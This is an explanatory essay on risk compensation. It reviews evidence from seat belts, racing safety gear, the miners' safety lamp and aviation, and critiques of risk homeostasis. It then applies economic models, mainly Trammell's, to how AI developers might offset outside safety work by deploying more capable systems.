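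A better view of the track is a real improvement to a railway crossing, but it may not make drivers safer. Ward and Wilde (1996) measured how fast drivers approached an unguarded crossing before and after work that let them see further along the line. Drivers approached faster afterwards, and the researchers found no net gain in safety. Drivers at another crossing, which had not changed, behaved as before. The faster driving seems to have fully offset the benefit of the better view, but this evidence comes from a single crossing, and the researchers judged safety from the way people drove, not from collisions with trains.

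Extra information can have a similar effect. In Israel, some traffic lights blinked green for the last two or three seconds before turning yellow, to help drivers decide whether to stop. Hakkert and Mahalel found in 1978 that crashes increased where these lights were installed. Evans suspects that drivers used the warning to try to get through before the light changed, and that some then changed their minds and braked, and were hit by the driver behind.

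### Racing drivers

Some of the best evidence for a large behavioural response comes from NASCAR, the main American stock car racing organisation. Racing suits this kind of research because records list every accident in every race, mostly the same drivers compete each week, and officials decide what safety equipment they must use.

Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007) that NASCAR drivers raced more recklessly and had more accidents as their cars became safer. After the driver Dale Earnhardt died in a crash in February 2001, NASCAR made drivers wear a restraint that stops the head from being thrown forward. Adam Pope and Robert Tollison found in *"Rubbin' Is Racin'"* (2010) that accidents became more frequent once drivers had to wear it.

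Drivers can have more accidents and still keep some of the benefit. If new equipment makes an accident half as likely to injure the driver, accidents must double before injuries return to their old level. Three other drivers had died in NASCAR's national series in the year before Earnhardt's death. In the two decades after the rule, no driver died in a race in its top series. Tracks also installed softer walls and NASCAR redesigned its cars during those years, so the restraint doesn't account for all of the improvement, but any extra risks the drivers took did not cancel the combined effect of these changes on deaths.

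Those other changes also make it less certain that the restraint caused the extra accidents, since a new car or a closer championship can change how people race. Racing drivers are also very different from ordinary ones. Evans calculates that drivers in the Indianapolis 500, another American race, died at 1,400 times the rate of ordinary drivers over the same distance. He doubts that commuters weigh risks as racing drivers do, since racing drivers stand to gain so much from going slightly faster. Racing drivers also have rivals ready to overtake them if they hold back, which makes their position closer to that of a company competing to build the best AI system.

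### The miners' safety lamp

In all these cases, individuals chose how much risk to take, and most of them faced that risk themselves. With the safety lamp, companies made that choice. Coal miners in the early nineteenth century often worked by candlelight, and the flame could ignite firedamp, the explosive gas that seeps out of coal. In 1815 Humphry Davy designed a lamp whose flame burned inside a fine wire gauze. The gauze absorbed so much heat that the flame would not normally ignite the gas outside.

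Mine owners had left some coal alone because it was too gassy to work by candlelight. The safety lamp let them send miners in to get it. In 1835 a House of Commons committee counted 447 deaths in the mines of Northumberland and Durham in the 18 years before the lamp came into use, and 538 in the 18 years after. On the face of it, deaths rose by 20% even though the lamp made each miner's light much safer.

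The committee attributed the rise in deaths to much higher coal output, including coal from seams that nobody had dared to work before. Part of this change is more mining, and part is a move to more dangerous mining. If output grew by more than 20%, deaths per ton of coal fell even though total deaths rose. The figures therefore show only that the lamp did not bring total deaths below their earlier level, not that mining became more dangerous per miner or per ton of coal.

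The death counts also can't show how many people would have died without the lamp. Demand for coal was growing, and owners might have dug deeper and gassier mines anyway, using candles. The counts are unreliable too, because Britain had no government inspectors checking safety underground until 1850, and a rise in recorded deaths could partly reflect better records. A strong draught could also blow the lamp's flame through the gauze, and the light was so dim that some miners opened the lamp to see better. The draught problem means the lamp gave less protection than its inventor expected, which is different from risk compensation.

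Even so, the lamp shows how a safety device can lead a company to take on work it had thought too dangerous. An AI company that releases a more capable system because it has better safeguards would be doing much the same.

Klick and Stratmann's *Offsetting Behavior in the Workplace* (2003) studied government safety inspections of American workplaces in the 1990s. Inspectors tend to go where work is most dangerous, so the researchers used a statistical method intended to separate the effect of inspections from the danger that prompted them. They found that more inspections led to higher death rates. If the method worked, something more than offset the benefit of inspections, but death rates alone don't show whether managers or workers changed their behaviour.

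### When people compensate

In a lecture published in 2000, the injury researcher James Hedlund proposed four conditions for judging when risk compensation is likely, which Vrolix sets out with his reasoning:

1. **Visibility:** people notice the measure.
2. **Effect:** it affects them, either by changing how the task feels or by making them feel safer.
3. **Motivation:** they have something to gain by changing their behaviour.
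4. **Control:** they are free to change it.

Hedlund states these conditions as reasons not to expect compensation. If people don't notice a measure, for example, they are unlikely to respond to it. Steel beams inside a car door meet none of the first three conditions for most drivers, and Evans knows of no invisible safety change that has produced a measurable response.

Seat belts, anti-lock brakes and racing safety gear score differently:

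| Condition | Seat belts | Anti-lock brakes | Racing safety gear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people notice it? | Yes, they fasten it themselves | Yes, once they have felt or seen it work | Yes, they wear it or know the car has it |
| Does it affect them? | Weakly, because the car drives as before and crashes are rare | Strongly, because the car stops and steers differently | Strongly, because crashes are a normal part of racing |
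| Do they gain by changing? | Slightly, by saving a little time | Yes, especially taxi drivers | Yes, by winning places and prize money |
| Can they change? | Yes, within traffic and speed limits | Yes, within the same limits | Yes, though officials can punish reckless driving |
| What happened? | Little or no offset | No net fall in crashes in the Munich trial | More accidents, but not more deaths |

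Belts differ from the other two mainly on the second and third conditions. A belt does nothing until a crash, and most drivers rarely think about crashing. Evans argues that people respond far more to how likely a harm is than to how severe it is, which is why a likely $20 fine slows drivers down more than a remote chance of death. He adds that people would drive very carefully in a car full of dynamite set to explode at the slightest bump, because death would then be a real possibility. Death is a more realistic possibility for racing drivers than for most drivers, which may be why they respond to equipment that only protects them in a crash.

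Airbags are harder to fit into this scheme. Like belts, they only help in a crash, so drivers should hardly respond to them. But Hoffer and Millner (1992) examined insurance records for 21 car models that had just gained a driver's airbag and found that injury claims had risen relative to other cars for 16 of them. Peterson and colleagues (1995), using more models and years, found an increase in two of the four yearly comparisons and no effect in the others. They also concluded from fatal crashes in Virginia that people drove cars with airbags more aggressively. However, different people may have bought the cars with airbags, and an injury claim can be for a bruise, whereas airbags are meant to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

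Hedlund's conditions are also limited as a method of prediction, because they don't give a value for f, and anyone scoring belts and brakes today already knows how they turned out. But they are more useful than a theory that fits every result, because someone can score a new measure before knowing its effect and turn out to be wrong. *A Primer on Risk Compensation* (Masliah, 2018) repeats the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik's complaint that risk homeostasis does fit every result. If accidents stay the same after a safety measure, the theory's supporters say people kept to their target level of risk, and if accidents fall, they say the target must have changed.

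Elvik's list of conditions, which Vrolix also reviews, includes one that Hedlund's lacks. Elvik expects more compensation when people were already careful because of the particular danger that the measure reduces. Drivers who slow down on a narrow road will speed up when someone widens it. Mine owners had avoided gassy seams because of explosions, so the lamp removed their reason for avoiding them. Few people drove slowly because they had no seat belt, so most had little caution to give up when they got one.

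## What the seat belt record refutes and what it leaves open

Anyone who accepts the fourth premise, that the response to AI safety work adds at least as much danger as the work removes, needs a reason to expect so large a response. People who argue about this tend to run together three different claims:

- The weak claim is that people sometimes respond to safety by taking more risk.
- The universal claim is that they always respond enough to cancel the improvement.
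- The conditional claim is that they respond enough to cancel it when certain conditions hold.

The weak claim can't establish the premise, because people who offset only part of a safety gain still end up safer. The universal claim would establish it, since developers are people, but it is false of drivers, so an argument that relies on it proves too much. The conditional claim is harder to refute, because seat belts count against it only if drivers met its conditions and kept the added safety anyway.

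### Risk homeostasis

The best-known version of the universal claim is Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) explains it with an imaginary cigarette that is half as deadly as an ordinary one. Smokers who had limited their smoking only for their health now smoke twice as much, so each runs the same risk as before. Fewer people quit and more start, so deaths from smoking rise. People then cut down on other unhealthy habits that they enjoy less, and total deaths from lifestyle stay about the same.

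Wilde's central idea is a target level of risk, the amount of risk people will accept in return for what they gain by taking it. They don't have to enjoy danger. A driver who is late for work may accept more risk simply because time matters more that morning. The theory compares the process to a thermostat:

1. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with their target.
2. If the perceived risk is below the target, they drive faster, pay less attention or travel more. If it is above, they take more care.
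3. Their combined behaviour produces the accident rate.
4. They learn about the accident rate, perhaps after a long delay, and revise their view of the risk.

On this theory, better brakes reduce accidents only until drivers adjust, just as a warm day changes the temperature of a house only until the heating adjusts. Accidents fall permanently only if people start to want less risk, for example because an employer pays a bonus for accident-free driving.

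Wilde's prediction concerns accidents per hour on the road and per head of population, whereas the studies of state belt laws measured deaths per mile. But the theory is hard to defend on that basis. Deaths per hour equal deaths per mile multiplied by average speed, so if a law cuts deaths per mile by 9%, average speed must rise by about 10%, for example from 50 miles an hour to 55, to keep deaths per hour the same. On the test track Leonard Evans described, people did not systematically change speed when they put on a belt.

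The encyclopaedia's best evidence comes from Finland, where researchers put reflector posts along 548 kilometres of randomly chosen road and left another 586 kilometres without them. Drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and the accident rate did not appear to fall. This is good evidence that drivers can offset all of the benefit of one particular improvement. Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right is weaker evidence. Serious accidents fell sharply at first, then returned to their earlier trend as people found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. This shows that drivers take care when they are frightened and later relax, which we would also expect under the weak claim.

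The encyclopaedia relies on a 1985 book by the British geographer John Adams for its claim that seat belt laws had not reduced death rates. The later American studies contradict that claim. The encyclopaedia also cites a 1994 experiment in which people who normally drove without a belt went faster and followed other cars more closely when they had to wear one. The result conflicts with Evans's view that belts hardly change how people drive, but it doesn't show that the riskier driving cancelled all of the belt's protection.

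Evans (1986), in *Risk Homeostasis Theory and Traffic Accident Data*, concluded that every set of accident data he examined was incompatible with the theory. He accepted that road users can cancel a safety benefit completely, but called this "not particularly common". Wilde (1986), in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data and of Risk Homeostasis*, replied that Evans's seven cases did not justify rejecting the theory, and that at least one of them was consistent with it. But the theory makes a universal claim, so one sound exception is enough to refute it, and the belt laws now look like one.

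A defender of Wilde's theory can still say that belt laws lowered people's target level of risk, or that people who were safer in their cars took up more dangerous hobbies. Replies like these are behind Rune Elvik's complaint that the theory fits every result. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor think their own experiment supports Wilde, but even they admit in *Risk homeostasis theory* that any short-term result could be reconciled with his theory, because it allows people to respond too much or too little at first.

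Their experiment fits the conditional claim better. Seventy people drove a simulator twice, once behind slow cars and once behind faster ones, which left less time to overtake safely. They collided with other vehicles less often in the faster condition, which was supposed to be riskier, so they more than made up for the added danger. The researchers suggest that people restore the old level of risk only when they can offset a change by behaving differently. However, drivers also had less reason to overtake the faster cars, so that condition may not have been riskier.

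Rejecting risk homeostasis does not require rejecting risk compensation. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes risk compensation as a pattern in what people do and homeostasis as one proposed psychological explanation for it. Participants did stand closer to someone wearing a mask, but the compensation was at best partial.

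### Does it matter who uses the argument?

The economist Albert Hirschman offered an explanation of why such arguments attract people even without much evidence. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), which Sunstein (2022) revisits in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, he described three standard objections to reform. Perversity is the objection that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve, futility that it will make no difference, and jeopardy that it will endanger something else of value. In terms of Evans's feedback parameter, futility means an f of −1 and perversity an f below −1. Peltzman's main result, that regulation had not affected the death rate, was therefore a claim of futility.

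In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a 1988 lecture that preceded the book, Hirschman traced the perversity argument from opponents of the French Revolution to critics of the modern welfare state. He suspected that people enjoy making the argument because it makes them feel cleverer than the reformers. He also showed that acting on the argument can do harm. In 1834 the British Parliament, persuaded that help for the poor created more poverty, restricted that help to workhouses grim enough to keep people away. The results were so bad that they discredited the argument for a long time.

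Hirschman accepted that perverse effects do occur, but thought them much rarer than people claim. He said seat belts, for example, might make some drivers less vigilant and so cause some accidents, but were unlikely to increase deaths. His general reason was that governments make policy in small, repeated steps, so they have a good chance of noticing and correcting policies that backfire. That reason is much less reassuring about AI if the danger is a catastrophe that can happen only once. Governments get new figures on road deaths every year, but several years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

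In Slate's *Risk compensation*, Tim Requarth (2021) uses Hirschman's analysis to make the stronger charge that risk compensation has served free-market economists as a ready-made objection to any safety rule, and has since given doctors and officials a reason to distrust the public. When Peltzman's study appeared in 1975, every American state except California required motorcyclists to wear helmets. Motorcycle groups lobbied against the laws, 28 states repealed them, and deaths rose sharply. Requarth thinks similar worries about false security delayed advice to wear masks in 2020 and probably cost lives. Scholars have raised related objections. *Give PrEP a chance* urges researchers studying PrEP, medicine that prevents HIV infection, to move on from the concept, and Faust (2025), in *From Invisible Hands to Perversity*, treats talk of "unintended consequences" as neoliberal rhetoric.

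Some of Requarth's history does not fit his charge. The motorcyclists mainly objected that helmet laws infringed their liberty, and the campaigner he mentions claimed that helmets caused neck injuries, which is a different argument from risk compensation. He also says that Peltzman found a rise in deaths, but Peltzman found no change. And he concedes that some compensation is real. He accepts that people would drive more carefully on a cliff road without guardrails, and that anti-lock brakes may not have reduced fatal crashes overall, though he doubts that risk compensation was the reason. He thinks compensation rarely, if ever, cancels the whole benefit of an effective safety rule.

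Even if opponents of regulation had invented the idea of risk compensation, it could still be true of a particular measure. Someone who dislikes helmet laws will repeat a study against helmets whether it is good or bad, so their repeating it is almost no evidence of the study's quality, though it is a reason to ask for data. Sunstein reaches much the same conclusion after finding that perversity arguments are sometimes right. He describes the claim that automatically enrolling workers in pensions can reduce total saving. More workers join, but if the scheme starts everyone at 3% of pay, some save less than they would have chosen for themselves. Anyone can test the claim by adding up what people save.

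Sunstein also suggests that people believe these arguments because they want them to be true. But people who have spent years on AI safety may be tempted to reject the arguments for the same reason, since they would naturally prefer to think that nobody will cancel out their work. The political charge doesn't fit the AI debate very well either. The economist Philip Trammell, who has worked through the logic of risk compensation for AI, suggests combining safety improvements with a legal cap on capability, which would itself be regulation.

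### The spike and the early aeroplane

The claim that people don't respond to safety at all also proves too much. It implies that drivers would tailgate just as much with a spear mounted on the steering wheel and pointed at their hearts, as in Armen Alchian's thought experiment.

In Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, Richard McKenzie credits the idea to the economist Tullock, though he admits the story has many "fathers". He recalls Tullock proposing a dagger to some colleagues at Virginia Tech in the early 1970s. One of them immediately objected that a driver about to hit a pedestrian would accelerate, because braking would throw the driver onto the blade.

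The dagger establishes little beyond the weak claim. Nearly everyone would drive more slowly, but some would still crash, and those crashes would be far deadlier. Commercial Motor's *John Adams* (1987) reports that Evans put a version of the question to safety experts, asking them to compare two imaginary vehicles, one built like a tank and the other flimsy, with a spike on its steering column. The experts disagreed about which would kill more of its own drivers, but they all thought the tank would kill more of the other people on the road. Like Evans's car full of dynamite, a spike would make death likely on an ordinary trip, so a strong response to it is weak evidence of how drivers respond to seat belts.

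Trammell's example comes from aviation and concerns how much people use a technology. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, he points out, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Making aircraft safer therefore allowed the total number of crashes to rise. But once aircraft were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, and there was much less room for people to respond by flying more recklessly. Some invented figures show how much the stage matters:

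| Stage | Chance of a crash per flight | Flights a year | Expected crashes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Usable aircraft | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| Mature aircraft | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3 |

The same technology produces an enormous offset at one stage of development and almost none at the next. When aircraft go from prototype to usable, engineers who assumed that the number of flights would stay the same would expect crashes to fall from 1 a year to 0.01. Crashes actually rise to 100, so f is −101. When aircraft go from usable to mature, the engineers would expect crashes to fall from 100 a year to 1. Crashes actually fall to 3, so f is only about −0.02.

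In real aviation, safety caused only part of the growth in flying, because aircraft also became faster, larger and cheaper to use. Some passengers would otherwise have died on ships or roads, and those who fly get something valuable in return for the risk. Still, Trammell only needs to show that a safety improvement can increase total harm when danger was the main thing keeping people from using a technology, which is hard to deny in the case of the first aeroplanes.

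### From drivers to AI developers

The road evidence comes almost entirely from the later stage. By the time the US government required seat belts in new cars, Americans were already driving nearly everywhere, and few had avoided driving because cars lacked belts. Studies of belts can therefore show how people respond when something they already use heavily becomes safer, but not what happens when a safeguard first makes a technology acceptable.

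AI development has something in common with both stages. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI systems, just as cars were already widely used in the 1960s, and making an ordinary chatbot slightly safer may hardly change how much people use it. But a developer might refuse to release a much more capable system until it had better safeguards, and work on those safeguards would be closer to work on the early aeroplane.

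Most drivers never measure how safe their cars are, but a company that tests its systems before release will notice a safety improvement and can deliberately take it into account. That makes a strong response more likely under James Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation. A company may also gain far more from a more capable system than a commuter gains from arriving two minutes early. But lawyers, regulators or concern for its reputation may stop the company from taking more risk in response, even if its engineers would like to.

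Researchers can average over millions of drivers, so one reckless person makes little difference to an estimate of f. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a study of Israeli records for a single year, suggests how much an average can hide. Cars with certain safety systems had more speeding tickets, but only where there were also parking tickets, which the researchers used as a sign of who tended to break rules. The systems may not have caused the speeding, since fast drivers may have been more likely to have them. But if a response is concentrated in a minority, an average over drivers is a poor guide to a handful of AI companies, any one of which might be unusually cautious or bold.

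Companies would also find it harder than drivers to correct their mistakes. In Wilde's theory, drivers who misjudge the danger eventually learn from the accidents around them. Actual risk can stay away from the target only if people consistently misjudge it, just as a thermostat with a faulty thermometer keeps a room at the wrong temperature. A catastrophe that has never happened has no accident rate to learn from, so a developer could keep overestimating or underestimating the danger. Even someone who accepted risk homeostasis would then have no reason to expect the actual risk from AI to stay constant.

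Each comparison gives a different starting estimate of f:

| Comparison | Why AI might resemble it | Starting estimate of f |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | People already use the technology, and the safeguard barely affects what they do with it | Near 0, or about −0.5 on a less favourable reading |
| Racing safety gear | Rivals overtake anyone who holds back | Between −1 and 0 for driver deaths |
| Early aviation | Hardly anyone will use the technology until it is safer | Far below −1 for total crashes |

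The racing estimate is rough because drivers had more accidents after the safety rules but did not die more often. The seat belt estimate rests on much better data than the other two, but this makes it more reliable only for seat belts. Counting how many past measures had a full offset would not give the right value for AI either, because researchers did not choose those measures at random and most involved vehicles that people were already using.

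Someone unsure which comparison is right could average them, but the result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose f is −0.1 if AI is like seat belts, −0.5 if it is like racing and −10 if it is like early aviation. With probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the average is about −0.66, so safety work still reduces expected harm by about a third of what engineers would predict. Moving five percentage points from seat belts to early aviation lowers the average to −1.15, which means safety work increases expected harm. Justifying one set of weights over the other would take evidence about AI developers rather than more study of seat belts, especially evidence about how much further developers would go if they were not afraid of causing harm.

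## How one developer would respond to safer technology

An AI developer that fears a catastrophe still has to decide how far to develop its technology, and safety work changes what it stands to gain or lose by going further. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) analyzes the simplest version of this decision, in which a single developer has no rivals, judges the danger correctly and leaves all safety work to outsiders. Because the developer does no safety work that outsiders could crowd out, any lost benefit must come from risk compensation.

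### The model

Outsiders first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses a capability level, C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The system either causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, straight away, or it turns out to be safe. The probability of survival is

P = e<sup>−C/S</sup>

Survival is certain at C = 0. It becomes less likely as C rises and more likely as S rises. The probability of survival depends only on the ratio of C to S, so if S doubles and the developer then doubles C, the danger is unchanged.

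If the system is safe, the developer's payoff is C + k. A catastrophe counts as zero, so k is how much better the developer thinks life without the system is than a catastrophe. Capability has no natural unit, so Trammell defines one unit of C as whatever increase makes the developer better off by one unit. The developer maximises its expected payoff:

P × (C + k) = e<sup>−C/S</sup> × (C + k)

Suppose it considers raising C very slightly. For each unit of C, the payoff from a safe system grows by a proportion 1/(C + k), while the chance of survival shrinks by a proportion 1/S. The developer should keep going while the gain is larger than the loss, and stop where they are equal:

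1/(C + k) = 1/S, which gives C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, even the smallest step costs more than it is worth, and the developer stays at C = 0. Otherwise, putting C = S − k into the formula for survival gives

P = e<sup>−(1 − k/S)</sup>

### Why the value of life without the system matters

Safety work now affects survival only through k/S. If k is zero, survival is e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 37%, however much safety work anyone does. If k is positive, survival falls as S grows, because k/S shrinks. If k is negative, survival rises as S grows, though less than it would if the developer had not responded. The table shows what happens when S doubles from 2 to 4.

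| k | Developer's choice of C | Survival before | Survival after, if C had not changed | Actual survival after | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises from 1 to 3 | 61% | 78% | 47% | 178% |
| 0 | rises from 2 to 4 | 37% | 61% | 37% | 100% |
| −1 | rises from 3 to 5 | 22% | 47% | 29% | 75% |

The developer always stops where C + k equals S, so when S doubles, C + k must double too. If k = 0, C doubles, which exactly cancels the improvement. If k = 1, part of the total is fixed, so C must more than double.

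A positive k produces the worst result because a developer with something to lose starts out cautious. With k = 1, it deploys nothing until S passes 1, so survival is certain at S = 1. Further safety work makes deployment worth the risk and then makes larger risks worth taking, so the chance of survival falls to 72% at S = 1.5, 61% at S = 2 and 47% at S = 4.

Trammell thinks k is typically positive, since a negative k means preferring an AI catastrophe to life without AI. The driver in the textbook model of seat belts, who offsets the whole benefit, corresponds to k = 0 because that driver places no value on staying at home. *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations* (Hause 2006) presents an older, more general model of people who can protect themselves from accidents. It gives precise conditions under which they more than offset a safety rule. In this model too, stronger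 risk aversion makes the offset relatively larger.

The developer is better off even as survival falls. With k = 1, its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89 when S goes from 2 to 4. Whether society also gains depends on what everyone else has at stake.

### A test that doesn't require knowing k

Nobody can observe k directly, but the model also gives a test based on behaviour. Since survival depends on C/S, offset is full when a 1% rise in S leads the developer to raise C by 1%. It is partial if C rises by less than that, and more than full if C rises by more. Economists call this percentage response an elasticity. For the developer in the model it is

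S/(S − k)

With k = 1, a 1% rise in safety work raises capability by 2% at S = 2, by 1.33% at S = 4 and by about 1.03% at S = 30. Survival therefore keeps falling towards 37%, but more and more slowly.

The test also applies to a developer with quite different motives, as long as survival depends on the ratio of C to S. If survival depends on something else, the break-even figure changes. In general, a developer fully offsets the safety work when it raises capability just enough to return the chance of survival to what it would have been without that work.

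### What happens at the ceiling

In the model so far, the developer can always gain more by raising C. Trammell calls this unrealistic, because more capable systems cost more to build and run. Even a developer with no fear of catastrophe would stop raising C at some ceiling. With k = 1 and a ceiling of C = 3, the developer reaches the ceiling at S = 4 and can't respond to further safety work by raising C.

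| S | C with a ceiling of 3 | Survival with the ceiling | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 72% | 72% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 6 | 3 | 61% | 43% |
| 12 | 3 | 78% | 40% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% | 38% |

As safety technology improves, survival follows a U shape. At first survival falls, because the developer responds to safety work by giving up restraint, which is the gap between C and the ceiling. Once there is no restraint left, each improvement makes the same system safer, and survival recovers.

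The effect of safety work depends on where it starts and how far it gets. Going from S = 2 to S = 4 is harmful, going from 2 to 6 makes no difference, and going from 2 to 12 clearly helps. From S = 4 or above, further progress can only help. At S = 1, the developer deploys nothing and survival is certain, so work that starts there can never quite restore that certainty.

Trammell illustrates distance from the ceiling with heroin and alcohol. Heroin is apparently more enjoyable than alcohol, but far fewer people use it, and he thinks the main reason is the danger. It also kills fewer people than alcohol. He expects that if heroin became as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does now. Modern flying is much nearer its ceiling, because an airline that stopped caring about safety could offer passengers little more than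 slightly cheaper tickets and the few minutes saved by skipping the safety video.

As Trammell points out, the sudden stop at the ceiling is artificial. A real developer would value each extra increase in capability a little less than the one before, and so would never become completely indifferent to safety. Let c be capability in ordinary units, and suppose that a safe system is worth 4 − 3e<sup>−c</sup>. This starts at 1 and approaches 4, as C + k did, but levels off gradually. If survival is e<sup>−c/S</sup>, the best choice is c = ln[3(S + 1)/4] once S is above one third. Survival falls from 100% at S = 1/3 to about 66% at S = 1.5, then rises to 72% at S = 4, 83% at S = 12 and 90% at S = 30. The U shape remains, but some risk compensation now continues while survival rises, offsetting about 39% of the improvement between S = 4 and S = 12.

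### Safety work as a price cut

Trammell explains the result by comparing the developer to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. A government that wants people to eat more carrots pays for better carrot farming, which makes carrots cheaper. The shopper probably buys more of them. If she sees the two vegetables as interchangeable, she buys fewer potatoes. If she likes them together in a stew, she may spend some of what she saved on extra potatoes.

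For the developer, capability is like carrots and survival is like potatoes. The developer gains capability by accepting a lower chance of survival. When S doubles, it can have twice as much capability at any given chance of survival, so the same drop in that chance gains it twice as much capability as before. Doubling S is therefore like halving the price of carrots, even though the name "safety work" suggests cheaper potatoes.

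With k = 0, the developer's payoff is P × C, which is zero if either survival or capability is zero, and safer technology doesn't change the level of survival it chooses. With a positive k, the payoff is P × C + k × P. Survival then has some value even without capability, which makes the two goods more interchangeable, so the developer shifts towards the one that safer technology has made easier to obtain.

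Safety work tends to have this effect because survival is already certain at C = 0. It can therefore improve survival only at higher levels of capability, which makes those levels more attractive. But the tendency holds only on average across the range, and a particular piece of work can have the opposite effect.

Suppose a developer with k = 1 must choose between a modest system with C = 1 and an ambitious one with C = 3. The table starts from S = 2 and compares work that makes both systems safer with work that makes only the modest one safer.

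| Safety work | Modest system: survival and expected payoff | Ambitious system: survival and expected payoff | Developer's choice | Resulting survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61%, 1.21 | 22%, 0.89 | Modest | 61% |
| Helps both | 78%, 1.56 | 47%, 1.89 | Ambitious | 47% |
| Helps only the modest system | 78%, 1.56 | 22%, 0.89 | Modest | 78% |

If safety work helps only the modest system, the developer gets more safety for the capability it gives up, so it has no reason to change its plans. Trammell therefore recommends work that makes it safer to deploy the systems developers were already going to deploy, without doing as much for systems they had held back out of fear. He adds that there are many other reasons to work on the most capable systems. For example, if most researchers already work on systems close to release, work on later ones is less likely to replace work someone else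 would have done.

The price analogy shows which way safer technology pushes the developer, but the size of the response depends on how risk varies with capability. Trammell says his results also hold when survival is S/(C + S), where doubling S still lets the developer deploy twice the capability at the same risk. But the developer's payoff then keeps growing with C whenever S is greater than k, so without a ceiling it always gains by deploying more capability. With k = 1 and a ceiling of 3, it deploys nothing until S passes 1 and then jumps straight to the ceiling. The small safety improvement that takes S past 1 cuts survival from 100% to 25%, but every later improvement raises it, to 50% at S = 3 and 80% at S = 12.

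### A developer that misjudges the danger

False reassurance makes survival less likely in this model, but it doesn't always change whether safety work helps. Suppose the developer always believes that outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have. It chooses C = 2S − k, and the true chance of survival becomes e<sup>−(2 − k/S)</sup>. With k = 1, survival is 37% at S = 1, 22% at S = 2 and 17% at S = 4. These figures are far lower than for a well-informed developer, but they fall as S rises for the same reason. With k = 0, survival is about 14% at every level of S, so the developer's response still cancels the whole benefit of the safety work.

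An overestimate that grows as safety work proceeds is more harmful. Suppose k = 0 and the developer treats S units of safety work as S<sup>2</sup> units. It is right at S = 1, but it believes there are 4 units at S = 2 and 16 at S = 4. Survival falls from 37% to 14% and then to 2%, whereas a well-informed developer would have kept it at 37%. A developer that instead underestimates safety work, treating S units as √S, raises C only from 1 to 2 when S goes from 1 to 4, and survival improves from 37% to 61%.

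For this reason, Trammell suggests favouring work that reduces risk by more than people think it does. The extreme version would be secret safety work, but he notes that a developer usually has to know about a technique to use it. He agreed with a commenter who proposed telling people whenever a safety project had achieved less than they believed.

Another commenter doubted that developers and outside safety researchers want different things, and suspected that they mainly disagree about the facts. Trammell accepted that this could well be the larger difference. He replied that the logic stays much the same if the two sides' estimates of how dangerous each system is differ only by a constant factor, but that the result changes if they disagree about how much additional safety work achieves.

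### Delays before the developer responds

In the model, the developer responds immediately and completely. Trammell contrasts this with a case where the developer sets C first and can't change it when outsiders add safety work afterwards, so every improvement raises the chance of survival. He thinks people often assume this second case when they judge the value of their own work, and that reality lies between the two because others do respond but take time.

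Until the developer responds, nothing offsets the improvement in safety. With k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 raises survival from 61% to 78% while C stays at 1, and survival drops to 47% only once the developer has moved to C = 3. A long delay therefore makes safety work more valuable. But if all the danger comes at the moment of deployment, the delay protects people only from systems the developer deploys before responding.

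Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two sources of danger. State hazard is the danger of having a system in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of training a more capable system with unknown properties, and it builds up with each gain in capability. A developer that delays the next step gives people more months with a safer version of the current system, which reduces state hazard, but the delay reduces step hazard only if researchers learn something useful in the meantime. In Gan's illustrative figures, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. If researchers learned nothing, and all the danger came from having the system, waiting would only prolong the exposure.

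Letting the developer earn money while it builds does not by itself change Trammell's answer. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that earn profits while continuously advancing a technology, at the risk of a disaster that permanently ends all profits. The risk stops when development stops. A firm without a competitor should stop where the proportional gain in profit from going further equals the rate at which disaster might strike. If that rate is a constant 1/S and the profit is C + k, the firm stops at C = S − k, as before.

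Timing can also be the thing that responds. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch an AI far more capable than humans, if the aim is to maximise the remaining years of life of people alive today. That is a very different aim from a company's, but the decision has a similar structure. People die at a rate m<sub>0</sub> before the launch (1 in 40 a year) and at a much lower rate m<sub>1</sub> after a successful one (1 in 1,400), because the AI cures diseases and ageing. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at p<sub>0</sub> and shrinks at a rate r as safety work progresses. Waiting makes the launch safer, but more people die before it happens. The best time to launch is

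t* = (1/r) × ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

and putting this into the formula for risk, p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup>, gives

risk at launch = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + r)

The starting risk p<sub>0</sub> does not appear in this formula. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best policy is to launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%, whether it began at 50% or at 25%. A breakthrough that halves the starting risk from 50% to 25% therefore brings the launch forward from 9.4 years to 2.8 years. The earlier launch fully offsets the reduction in AI risk, although fewer people die of other causes while they wait.

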